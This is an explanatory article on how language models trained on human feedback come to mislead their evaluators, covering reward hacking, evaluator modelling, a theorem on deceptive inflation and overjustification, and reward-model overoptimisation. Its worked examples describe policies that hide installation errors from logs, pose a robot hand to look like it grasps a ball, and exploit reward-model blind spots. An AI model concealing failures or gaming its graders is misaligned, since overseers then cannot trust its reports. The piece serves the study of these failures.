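# How language models trained on human feedback come to mislead their evaluators

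## Training on human feedback and two explanations of misleading answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. The method became widely known with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers of AI assistants still use it.

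People who rate answers can reward only what they notice. If a wrong answer looks right, it gets the same rating as a right one, and training makes both more probable, so a model can become more convincing faster than it becomes more correct. Researchers broadly accept this but disagree about the mechanism. One explanation is that training just reinforces whatever scored well. The other is that the model has come to represent the people and programs that judge it, and its answers depend partly on that representation. Under the first explanation, better ratings should train out a habit of sounding sure, but under the second, the model may behave well only when it represents its evaluator as competent.

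### From ratings to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that became standard. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and its language model GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. In the last step, GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer.

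The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Feedback training often makes models more truthful, and any explanation of how it leads them to mislead people has to be consistent with that.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual way to fit it, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

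P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that people pick each answer half the time, and a gap of 2 means that they pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. The formula has no term for truth, so if raters choose a polished error as often as the correct answer, the two get the same score. The ratings are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72% of the time.

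Training practice has changed since 2022. In the September 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer process, alongside training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds a third source of reward for open-ended work, a list of criteria, or rubric, that another language model uses to grade the answer. "Evaluator" therefore has to cover paid raters, users, reward models, and automated graders.

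### Three rewards and Goodhart's law

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The *true reward* measures whether an answer is actually good, for instance whether a program works on every input. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. The *human reward* is the rating that people give in practice. The rater is usually one person in a hurry, who takes shortcuts, overlooks subtle errors and tends to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The *training reward* is the score that the optimisation procedure maximises, typically the output of a reward model. Because the reward model is trained on human ratings, it inherits their flaws and adds some of its own.

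Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not raise the true reward. It doesn't always mislead people. Wen and colleagues mention an early summarisation system that was trained to maximise an automatic score called ROUGE and learned to write barely readable summaries with excellent scores. Any reader could see that the summaries were bad, so the training reward went up but the human reward did not. To mislead people, a policy has to exploit flaws that the reward model shares with the people it learned from, so that the human reward goes up as well. This is harder, because the policy never receives the human ratings directly during optimisation. It is also worse, because people who don't recognise bad output won't know to reject it.

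The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Approval may be a decent guide to correctness when answers haven't been optimised for it. Optimising for approval favours every way of gaining it, including ways that don't require a correct answer, so approval becomes a worse guide to correctness.

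### The objective, its solution and an example

Developers do not let the policy chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the procedure maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes each answer's probability under the new policy, divides by its probability under the starting policy, takes the logarithm, and averages over the new policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours answers that were improbable at the start. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

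Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues show, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or shares it among several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward. With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. One can equally read it as multiplying each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on that answer's score.

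Suppose a starting policy gives correct answers 50% of the time, plainly wrong ones 40%, and convincingly wrong ones 10%. Evaluators spot the plain errors but miss the convincing ones, so correct and convincingly wrong answers each get a reward of 2, and plainly wrong answers get 0. Let β be 1.

| Answer | Starting share | Reward | Multiplier | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 2 | 7.39 | 76% |
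| Plainly wrong | 40% | 0 | 1 | 8% |
| Convincingly wrong | 10% | 2 | 7.39 | 15% |

Accuracy has risen by 26 percentage points, but convincing errors have also risen, from 20% to 65% of all errors. This percentage is the evaluators' *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that they judge correct. It has risen even though the evaluators have not changed.

Five in six of the answers that evaluators approve are correct both before and after training, because correct answers and convincingly wrong ones increase by the same factor. Someone who relies only on approved answers is therefore no worse off. But evaluators catch only 35% of errors after training, down from 80%, and the correlation between approval and correctness falls from 0.82 to 0.54, an example of Goodhart's law. Halving β to 0.5 raises accuracy to 82%, but 93% of the remaining errors are then convincing.

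The results are worse if evaluators slightly prefer the polished error and give it a reward of 3 instead of 2. With β at 1, accuracy still improves, to about 61%. With β at 0.5, it drops to 40%, below where it started. This is a small example of what researchers call over-optimisation.

The formula describes an ideal endpoint that real training only approximates, and it can amplify only answers to which the starting policy already gives some probability. Within those limits, the example shows that misleading output need not be a sign of cunning. The policy is a list of three shares, each multiplied by a number, and it ends up misleading evaluators more often than before even though nothing in it represents an evaluator.

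### Selection without a picture of the evaluator

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a broader argument of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner objected to the common description of trained systems as pursuing reward. In algorithms such as PPO, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network. The adjustment makes whatever internal processing led to a well-scored action more likely to recur in similar situations. For example, if a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's processing at that moment concerns rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens that processing. It would strengthen processing about the button only if such processing had already helped to produce the action.

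Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because it selects equally for everything that reliably goes along with reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet few humans care about their genetic fitness as such.

The *selection explanation* attributes the misleading answers of feedback-trained models to selection alone. Raters liked assured, well-organised answers, so training produced a policy that gives such answers, including when it is wrong.

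Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 work that launched modern RLHF, objected in the comments beneath the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore a policy of trying to do the task, so training should come to favour it. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, applied this to human feedback, where a model can nearly always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highest. Steve Byrnes agreed that this holds "other things equal" but pointed out that they often are not, since the training procedure can favour a simpler policy over one that scores a little higher. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much extra reward a policy gains by modelling the evaluator, and whether that is enough for training to produce one that does.

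In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner still holds that language models do not pursue the reward signal for its own sake, but withdraws one of the original arguments. That argument relied on the assumption that a system early in training knows nothing about reward, and so has no thoughts about reward to reinforce. Language models, however, have already read about rewards and training by that point. This concession matters more than the essay's main claim for explaining misleading answers, because a model could use predictions about its evaluator without caring about reward.

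### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show what such a model might be like inside. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show. A second part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" To train the reporter, people watch videos of simple situations, where they can be confident of what happened, and write down the right answers.

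Two very different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* translates the system's representation of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the system's actions to predict what a person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal. The direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would answer that it is still there, even though the system must have represented the tampering to predict what the camera would show.

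The two give identical answers in situations that people judge correctly, so the training data cannot separate them there. Where people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since the problem they describe arises without them. But mistakes are common in ordinary feedback training, and when raters share a misconception, simulating their judgment scores higher than answering honestly.

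This is the *evaluator-modelling explanation*, in which the model represents what its evaluator believes or rewards and chooses its answer partly on that basis. The thought experiment shows that such a system is possible and that ordinary training would not rule it out. It gives no reason to think that any existing model works this way, and a network might get most of the available reward through simpler shortcuts, such as always sounding sure. The two explanations are compatible, because selection would have produced any human simulator that emerged. The open question is what selection has produced in existing models.

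### Three grades of dependence on the evaluator

The phrase "represents its evaluator" is too broad to test, so it helps to distinguish three grades of representation. An invented model that answers questions about whether a herbal remedy works will illustrate all three.

The weakest grade is a fixed habit that evaluators like, such as writing in a confident tone and listing supporting evidence, whoever is asking. In the next grade, the model responds to cues about the particular evaluator. It calls a herbal remedy effective when the user has mentioned a love of herbal medicine, and doubtful when the user has mentioned working in a hospital. A learned association between certain phrases and well-rated answers would be enough to produce this behaviour, even though it looks like tact or guile. In the strongest grade, the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the evaluator change.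 For example, if it learns from an unrelated document that its graders now mark down any praise of herbal remedies, it becomes sceptical of them, even though the prompt is identical and no grader has yet penalised it.

Experiments can separate these explanations by keeping the question fixed and varying the description of the person asking. If the answers stay the same, the misleading answers are only a habit. If they change, the model is at least responding to cues about the person, and a second experiment can use evaluators unlike any in training. A learned association should weaken with these evaluators, while a model that infers what a person believes should still adapt its answers.

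The strongest grade requires changing the model's belief without changing the prompt or the reward history. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this by training two copies of one model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader favours a certain behaviour and another authority, such as the developer's leadership, favours the opposite. The other set swaps their preferences. Both copies have the same reward history and are given the same tasks with identical prompts, so neither an old habit nor a cue in the prompt can explain a systematic difference between them. Exposure to a topic is also a poor explanation, since both sets of documents discuss both behaviours.

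Evidence that takes less work to gather tends to be ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows its developers' intentions and one that follows its grader act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, which is most of the time in a well-designed training run. The reasoning that many models write before they answer, the *chain of thought*, is limited evidence because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. In the follow-up essay, Turner adds that a chain of thought that mentions reward can be read in several ways, since the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well or repeating a phrase picked up from texts about AI.

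### Misleading and deceiving

An answer misleads if it leaves its reader with a false belief, so researchers can measure whether answers mislead without a theory of what goes on inside the model. Wen and colleagues use the word in this sense. They use the term *unintended sophistry* for cases where a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers through training that wasn't designed to teach this. "Unintended" refers to the developers' aims and leaves open whether the model intends anything.

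Deception requires intent. A deceiver thinks a statement is false, expects the listener to believe it, and makes it at least partly for that reason. The policy in the worked example misleads but cannot deceive, because it has no beliefs about the facts or its audience. Even the strongest grade of dependence on the evaluator is not deception by itself. A model might adapt its programming style to a grader's taste, which involves no falsehood, or it might accurately predict its evaluator's beliefs while sharing the same mistake. To show deception, a researcher has to establish what the model represents as true, and that it would have answered differently if it had expected the evaluator to recognize the answer as false.

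## Errors the evaluator cannot see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the method that became RLHF, describes an early case of human feedback rewarding the wrong thing. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that on video it only seemed to be holding the ball.

### The robot hand

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop. A policy network starts by acting more or less at random. People watch pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the clip in which better things happen. They usually choose within five seconds. As in later RLHF, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. These steps run at the same time, so the evaluators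 keep seeing clips of the policy's changed behaviour.

The researchers told evaluators to judge only what they saw in a clip. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but the researchers removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

The loop is enough to explain the robot hand's behavior. In some clips, the hand happened to overlap the ball on screen. In a flat image with few depth cues, a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand gripping it, so evaluators preferred those clips, the reward model learned to score them highly, and the policy produced more of them. Later comparisons could not correct the error because the evaluators made the same mistake each time. The policy was probably also far more likely to cover the ball by chance than to grip it.

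This case is poor evidence that the policy had its evaluators in mind, although OpenAI's statement that such policies "trick the evaluators" suggests it did. With a single camera angle, "between the camera and the ball" is just a certain distance and direction from the ball, and a policy can steer towards that position without representing a camera or a person. This policy had read nothing about people, and its only information about them was the predicted score. A fixed habit is enough to explain what it did. If someone had moved the camera and the hand had followed the new line of sight, the policy would at least have been responding to a cue about the view. OpenAI instead solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

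### True value and apparent value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, generalize the robot hand example into a theory. In their model, a policy acts in an environment and sees everything that happens there, but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a camera image or a log file. This is called *partial observability*. Different courses of events can produce the same observations, so the evaluator forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced them, and judges by the average value under that belief. If a video leaves an evaluator 70% sure that the hand is holding the ball, and a grasp is worth 10 points and a miss nothing, the clip earns 7 points whether or not the hand is holding the ball.

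Every policy therefore has a *true value*, the total reward it earns on average, and an *apparent value*, the total reward the evaluator would credit it with on average. The evaluator overestimates the reward of some sequences of events and underestimates that of others. Averaging the two kinds of mistake separately gives the policy's overestimation error and underestimation error, both of which are zero or positive.

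Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of failure, each by comparison with the policy that has the highest true value:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a larger overestimation error than the best policy, and a higher apparent value.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a smaller underestimation error than the best policy, and a lower true value.

A model engages in deceptive inflation when it makes things look better than they are, and in overjustification when it gives up real performance to look good. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting proving how much work they did, when fifteen minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to planning.

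"Deceptive" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and "pursuit" means only that the policy scores higher on apparent value. If deception is taken to require intent, deceptive inflation counts as misleading rather than deceptive. Deceptive inflation is also defined by comparison with the best policy, so, oddly, a policy can give people false beliefs and still not count as deceptive if the best policy would have misled them more. The podcast host Daniel Filan raised this point with Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors (Filan (2024), in *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*).

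### The theorem

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest apparent value, but this policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy has a lower apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

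The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left-hand side is larger for the trained policy. The right-hand side must also be larger, which requires a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. A higher overestimation error combined with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error combined with a lower true value is overjustification. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result quantitatively, saying that the evaluator's errors must favour the trained policy by at least as much as it loses in true value.

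The result assumes a single evaluator with fixed preferences, who chooses between two options with the probabilities given by the standard reward-model formula, applied to apparent values. It assumes that training has unlimited comparisons and treats the evaluator as if they saw everything. It also assumes that a given state of the environment always produces the same observation, and that the policy is exactly optimal, with no penalty for moving away from a starting model. Lang and colleagues regard their model of human choice as generous, since real people are less consistent, and they expect outcomes in practice to be at least as bad.

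The theorem holds for almost any beliefs the evaluator might have, sensible or absurd. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy produced the behaviour would avoid the problem. If they knew that a policy always hides its failures, for example, they would not take its silence as evidence that nothing went wrong, and their errors would cancel out on average. Real evaluators cannot know the policy exactly, because it is still changing while they rate its behaviour.

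### A software installation in numbers

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that sets up software while an evaluator reads the log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The agent can stop there or also install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics cards, which earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the user dislikes having failures hidden.

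Successes always appear in the log. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the first step. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that an evaluator who sees a driver-only log thinks there is a 50% chance that it conceals a failure. The outcome is then equally likely to be worth 1 point or −5, so the evaluator scores it −2. A visible failure gets −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the evaluator's score from −4 to −2, even though it lowers the outcome's true value from −4 to −5.

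| Policy (50% success, 50% suspicion) | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on this evaluator's feedback selects the policy that hides errors, whose value the evaluator overestimates by 1.5 points. This is deceptive inflation. It goes away only if a driver-only log looks worse to the evaluator than an admitted failure, which happens when the evaluator thinks the probability that such a log hides a failure is above about 83%. If users minded hidden failures more, so that hiding one subtracted an extra 5 points instead of 1, a probability above 50% would be enough.

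More suspicion is not a general remedy, however. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%.

| Policy (10% success, 90% suspicion) | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −4.4 |

The agent ought to stop after the driver, but this evaluator distrusts the log that stopping leaves. Training therefore selects a policy that attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging to show that it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points. A more trusting evaluator would not help, because below 83% suspicion training again selects a policy that hides errors. When the chance of success is above zero but under a third, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. An attempt with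 its errors hidden always looks at least as good as stopping, because it either leaves the same log or produces a visible success.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy library. A successful NumPy installation doesn't show up in the log unless the agent turns on detailed output, which the user would rather not see. If the evaluator is 90% confident that a log with no NumPy output means NumPy was installed, training produces an agent that skips the installation, and the evaluator overestimates its performance by 4.5 points. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, the agent turns on the detailed output.

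The agent that skips NumPy also meets the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator would slightly underestimate the best policy but does not underestimate this one at all. The definition is broader than the name suggests, since this agent does not try to justify its behavior to anyone.

Lang and colleagues checked the arithmetic by simulation. They fitted a reward model to the choice probabilities of an artificial evaluator and computed the best policy for that model, over a range of suspicion levels and penalties. Behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and did so in all but four cases in the NumPy example.

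### Optimal behaviour says little about mechanism

Each policy in these simulations is a list of one action per state. An algorithm called value iteration computes the list by working backwards from the rewards the model has learned, and the evaluator's beliefs affect the list only through those rewards. Like the policy in the earlier three-answer example, the list contains no representation of the evaluator, but it can still meet the definition of deceptive inflation.

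Emmons told Filan that the definition is deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes" and covers anything a system learns through trial and error. A human simulator, which predicts what the evaluator will conclude and acts on that prediction, could reach the same apparent value as the list. The theorem groups policies by their results, so it cannot show whether the selection explanation or the evaluator-modelling explanation is correct.

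The theorem also describes only the optimal policy. Emmons said that the team had not analysed how training would reach it or what policies short of it would be like. For an actual language model, the theorem identifies a direction in which feedback pushes, but not how far the model moves.

The two explanations differ on how much a policy gains by telling evaluators apart, and the installation example can help with that question too. The theorem assumes a single evaluator, but suppose there are two kinds in equal numbers, with suspicions of 50% and 90%, and that CUDA installs successfully half the time. Always logging errors has an apparent value of 3.5. Always hiding them averages 3.9, since it looks worth 4.5 to the trusting evaluators and 3.3 to the suspicious ones. Hiding errors only from the trusting evaluators averages 4.0. Always hiding errors therefore achieves four fifths of the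 available gain, and the rest may be too small to justify a more sophisticated policy. Other numbers would make the difference larger, so the incentive to distinguish between evaluators depends on how much they differ and how much apparent value a policy loses by treating them all alike.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Ordinary training goes wrong by crediting feedback to what happened, when the evaluator was responding to what they believed had happened. If developers knew those beliefs, they could reinterpret the feedback. In the NumPy example, the trusting evaluator gives a Python-only log 5.5 points, thinking it 90% likely that NumPy is installed. Comparisons between other logs, which the evaluator can read without any doubt, show that stopping after Python is worth 1 point. The value x of a quiet, successful installation follows from

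5.5 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x

so x is 6. A policy trained on the corrected values installs NumPy quietly, which is what the user wanted.

This treatment does not work for the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their rewards, which is 10 points. Rewards of 10 and 10 fit the feedback, but so do 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for a success with errors discarded, and a policy trained on the second pair would hide errors. More comparisons cannot show which pair is correct, because both pairs would produce the same feedback.

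Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and characterise it exactly. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for individual states into values for whole courses of events, and B the matrix that turns those values into apparent ones. The ambiguity is

ker B ∩ im Γ

The errors the evaluator cannot see are changes to the values that some assignment of rewards could produce (im Γ) but that make no difference to how anything looks to the evaluator (ker B). If zero is the only such change, feedback determines the true values up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. Small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs then lead to only small mistakes about the values. If there are other such changes, some reward functions that fit the feedback can be worse to optimise than the uncorrected one.

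Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four settings where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. It succeeded in three, but in the fourth, the CUDA installation with 50% suspicion, the agent kept hiding errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, the CUDA installation with 90% suspicion, and they attributed that success to luck.

All of this requires specifying the evaluator's probability for every possible course of events, which is hopeless outside toy problems. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. If an evaluator praises the robot hand and developers know that the evaluator believed it had grasped the ball, they can conclude that grasping deserves reward. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a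 more flexible model in place of an exact model of the evaluator's features, as long as it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the exact one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

Some evaluators would make mistakes even if they saw everything the system did and understood it correctly. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from misprediction, where people rate an answer before they experience its consequences. A user can read all of a recommendation and still not foresee the results of following it.

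Li and colleagues add a second evaluator with a fuller view instead of modelling beliefs, which they argue nobody can specify by hand for open-ended work. While the agent trains, a monitor model reads the complete record of its actions and points out anything deceptive. A separate verifier checks each accusation against the record, and the agent loses reward for those it confirms. The monitor trains alongside the agent, so it can adapt as the agent finds new ways to deceive. In experiments on small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced deception more than the strongest alternatives did. Li and colleagues also prove that honest behaviour is the agent's best strategy if the penalties outweigh the gains from deception and the verifier's errors stay small. Like the white lines in OpenAI's video, the method depends on the evidence being visible. It would fail if the agent had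 already deleted the errors from a log, unless the record also showed the deletion.

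## Exploiting a reward model's blind spots

The robot hand fooled people because they could not see enough. A language model's raters can usually read the whole answer, but the policy trains on a reward model's predictions of their ratings. Those predictions can be badly wrong even for answers that no rater would misjudge.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Training a reward model constrains its scores only for answers similar to those that people compared. For other answers, the model extrapolates from whatever pattern fit the training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score answers higher for being longer, and keep doing so for answers far longer than any in its training data, where the extra words add nothing.

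A randomly chosen answer will seldom fall in one of the reward model's blind spots. Optimisation makes such answers more common because it selects for high scores, and an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated. Underrated answers don't balance this out, since training makes them rarer. As the policy shifts towards high-scoring answers, its output also becomes less like the answers that people compared, so the scores become less reliable.

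Overrating alone does not make quality fall. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, so the score overstates the improvement, but more optimisation never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues call this *regressional Goodhart*. Quality falls only if the errors grow as answers move away from the training data, as in the length example. They call this *extremal Goodhart*.

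### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring these effects with human raters would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and, separately, *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

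The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

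Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, which delayed the decline in the gold score and raised its peak. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so the early climb was not much steeper. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the policy's gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it.

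Later experiments found similar limits. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a proxy could produce grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain in score were strictly proportional to that quantity, it would be only 40% larger with 300,000 comparisons than with 600. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows this exact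 formula.

### Exploitation by a model that never changes

Best-of-n never changes the model's weights, so the model cannot learn anything about its judge, as a policy might over the many updates of reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a neat formula. Rank every answer the model might give by its score, and let u be the fraction of answers that score lower than a particular one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the probability density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the kept answers. The average of log u for those answers is −1/n, which gives

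KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the exact divergence can be lower.

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but fall in a blind spot of the reward model. The reward model scores these last answers slightly above the correct ones, and the plainly wrong ones lowest.

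| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Kept answer is correct | Kept answer hits the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 90% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 8% | 92% |

Accuracy peaks at 93% with six draws and then collapses, a small example of overoptimisation. At 256 draws, more than 90% of the kept answers exploit the reward model. The model writing the answers has not changed, and each draw still has only a 1% chance of hitting the blind spot. It has received no feedback, so it cannot have learned what its evaluator rewards. Exploitation alone therefore cannot show that a policy models its evaluator.

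This argument has limits. A pretrained model might already write some answers with a reader's tastes in mind, and best-of-n might select those answers. But this would have to be shown separately, because the exploitation would look the same if the model weren't doing it. Also, if an exploit starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, 64 draws almost certainly won't produce it, while reinforcement learning may reach it through a series of small steps that each raise the score. This is still selection, but it can turn the policy into something different, whereas best-of-n leaves the policy fixed.

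Two of Gao and colleagues' results suggest that, in their experiments, exploiting the reward model did not depend on the policy learning what it scores highly. First, when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, reinforcement learning looked much like best-of-n, which selects among samples without training the policy, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Second, a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, even though a more capable model should be better at learning what the reward model scores highly. However, they tested only two sizes of an old model, and they thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might break down for policies that could.

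### Length, tone and formatting

Some blind spots are well known. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models. Four were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth, based on DeBERTa, was considerably older. To test for length bias, they paired correct and wrong solutions to school maths problems, each around 180 words long. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words and checked how often each reward model still scored them above the wrong ones. To test the effect of tone, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to questions from four benchmarks.

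| Reward model | Correct solution wins, normal length | Correct solution wins, padded | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

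The older reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of the same length, but it heavily rewarded padding. The newer models penalise padding, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a bias towards long answers. Training a policy against one of these newer models would push it towards shorter answers, even if they were somewhat less correct.

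The bias against hedging is worse in the newer reward models than in the old one, and it persists when the answer is wrong, which is when a hedge is most useful. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge only 2.4% of the time. A policy trained on such scores earns a higher reward by dropping its hedges, whether or not it knows the answer, so this training alone can produce a confident tone.

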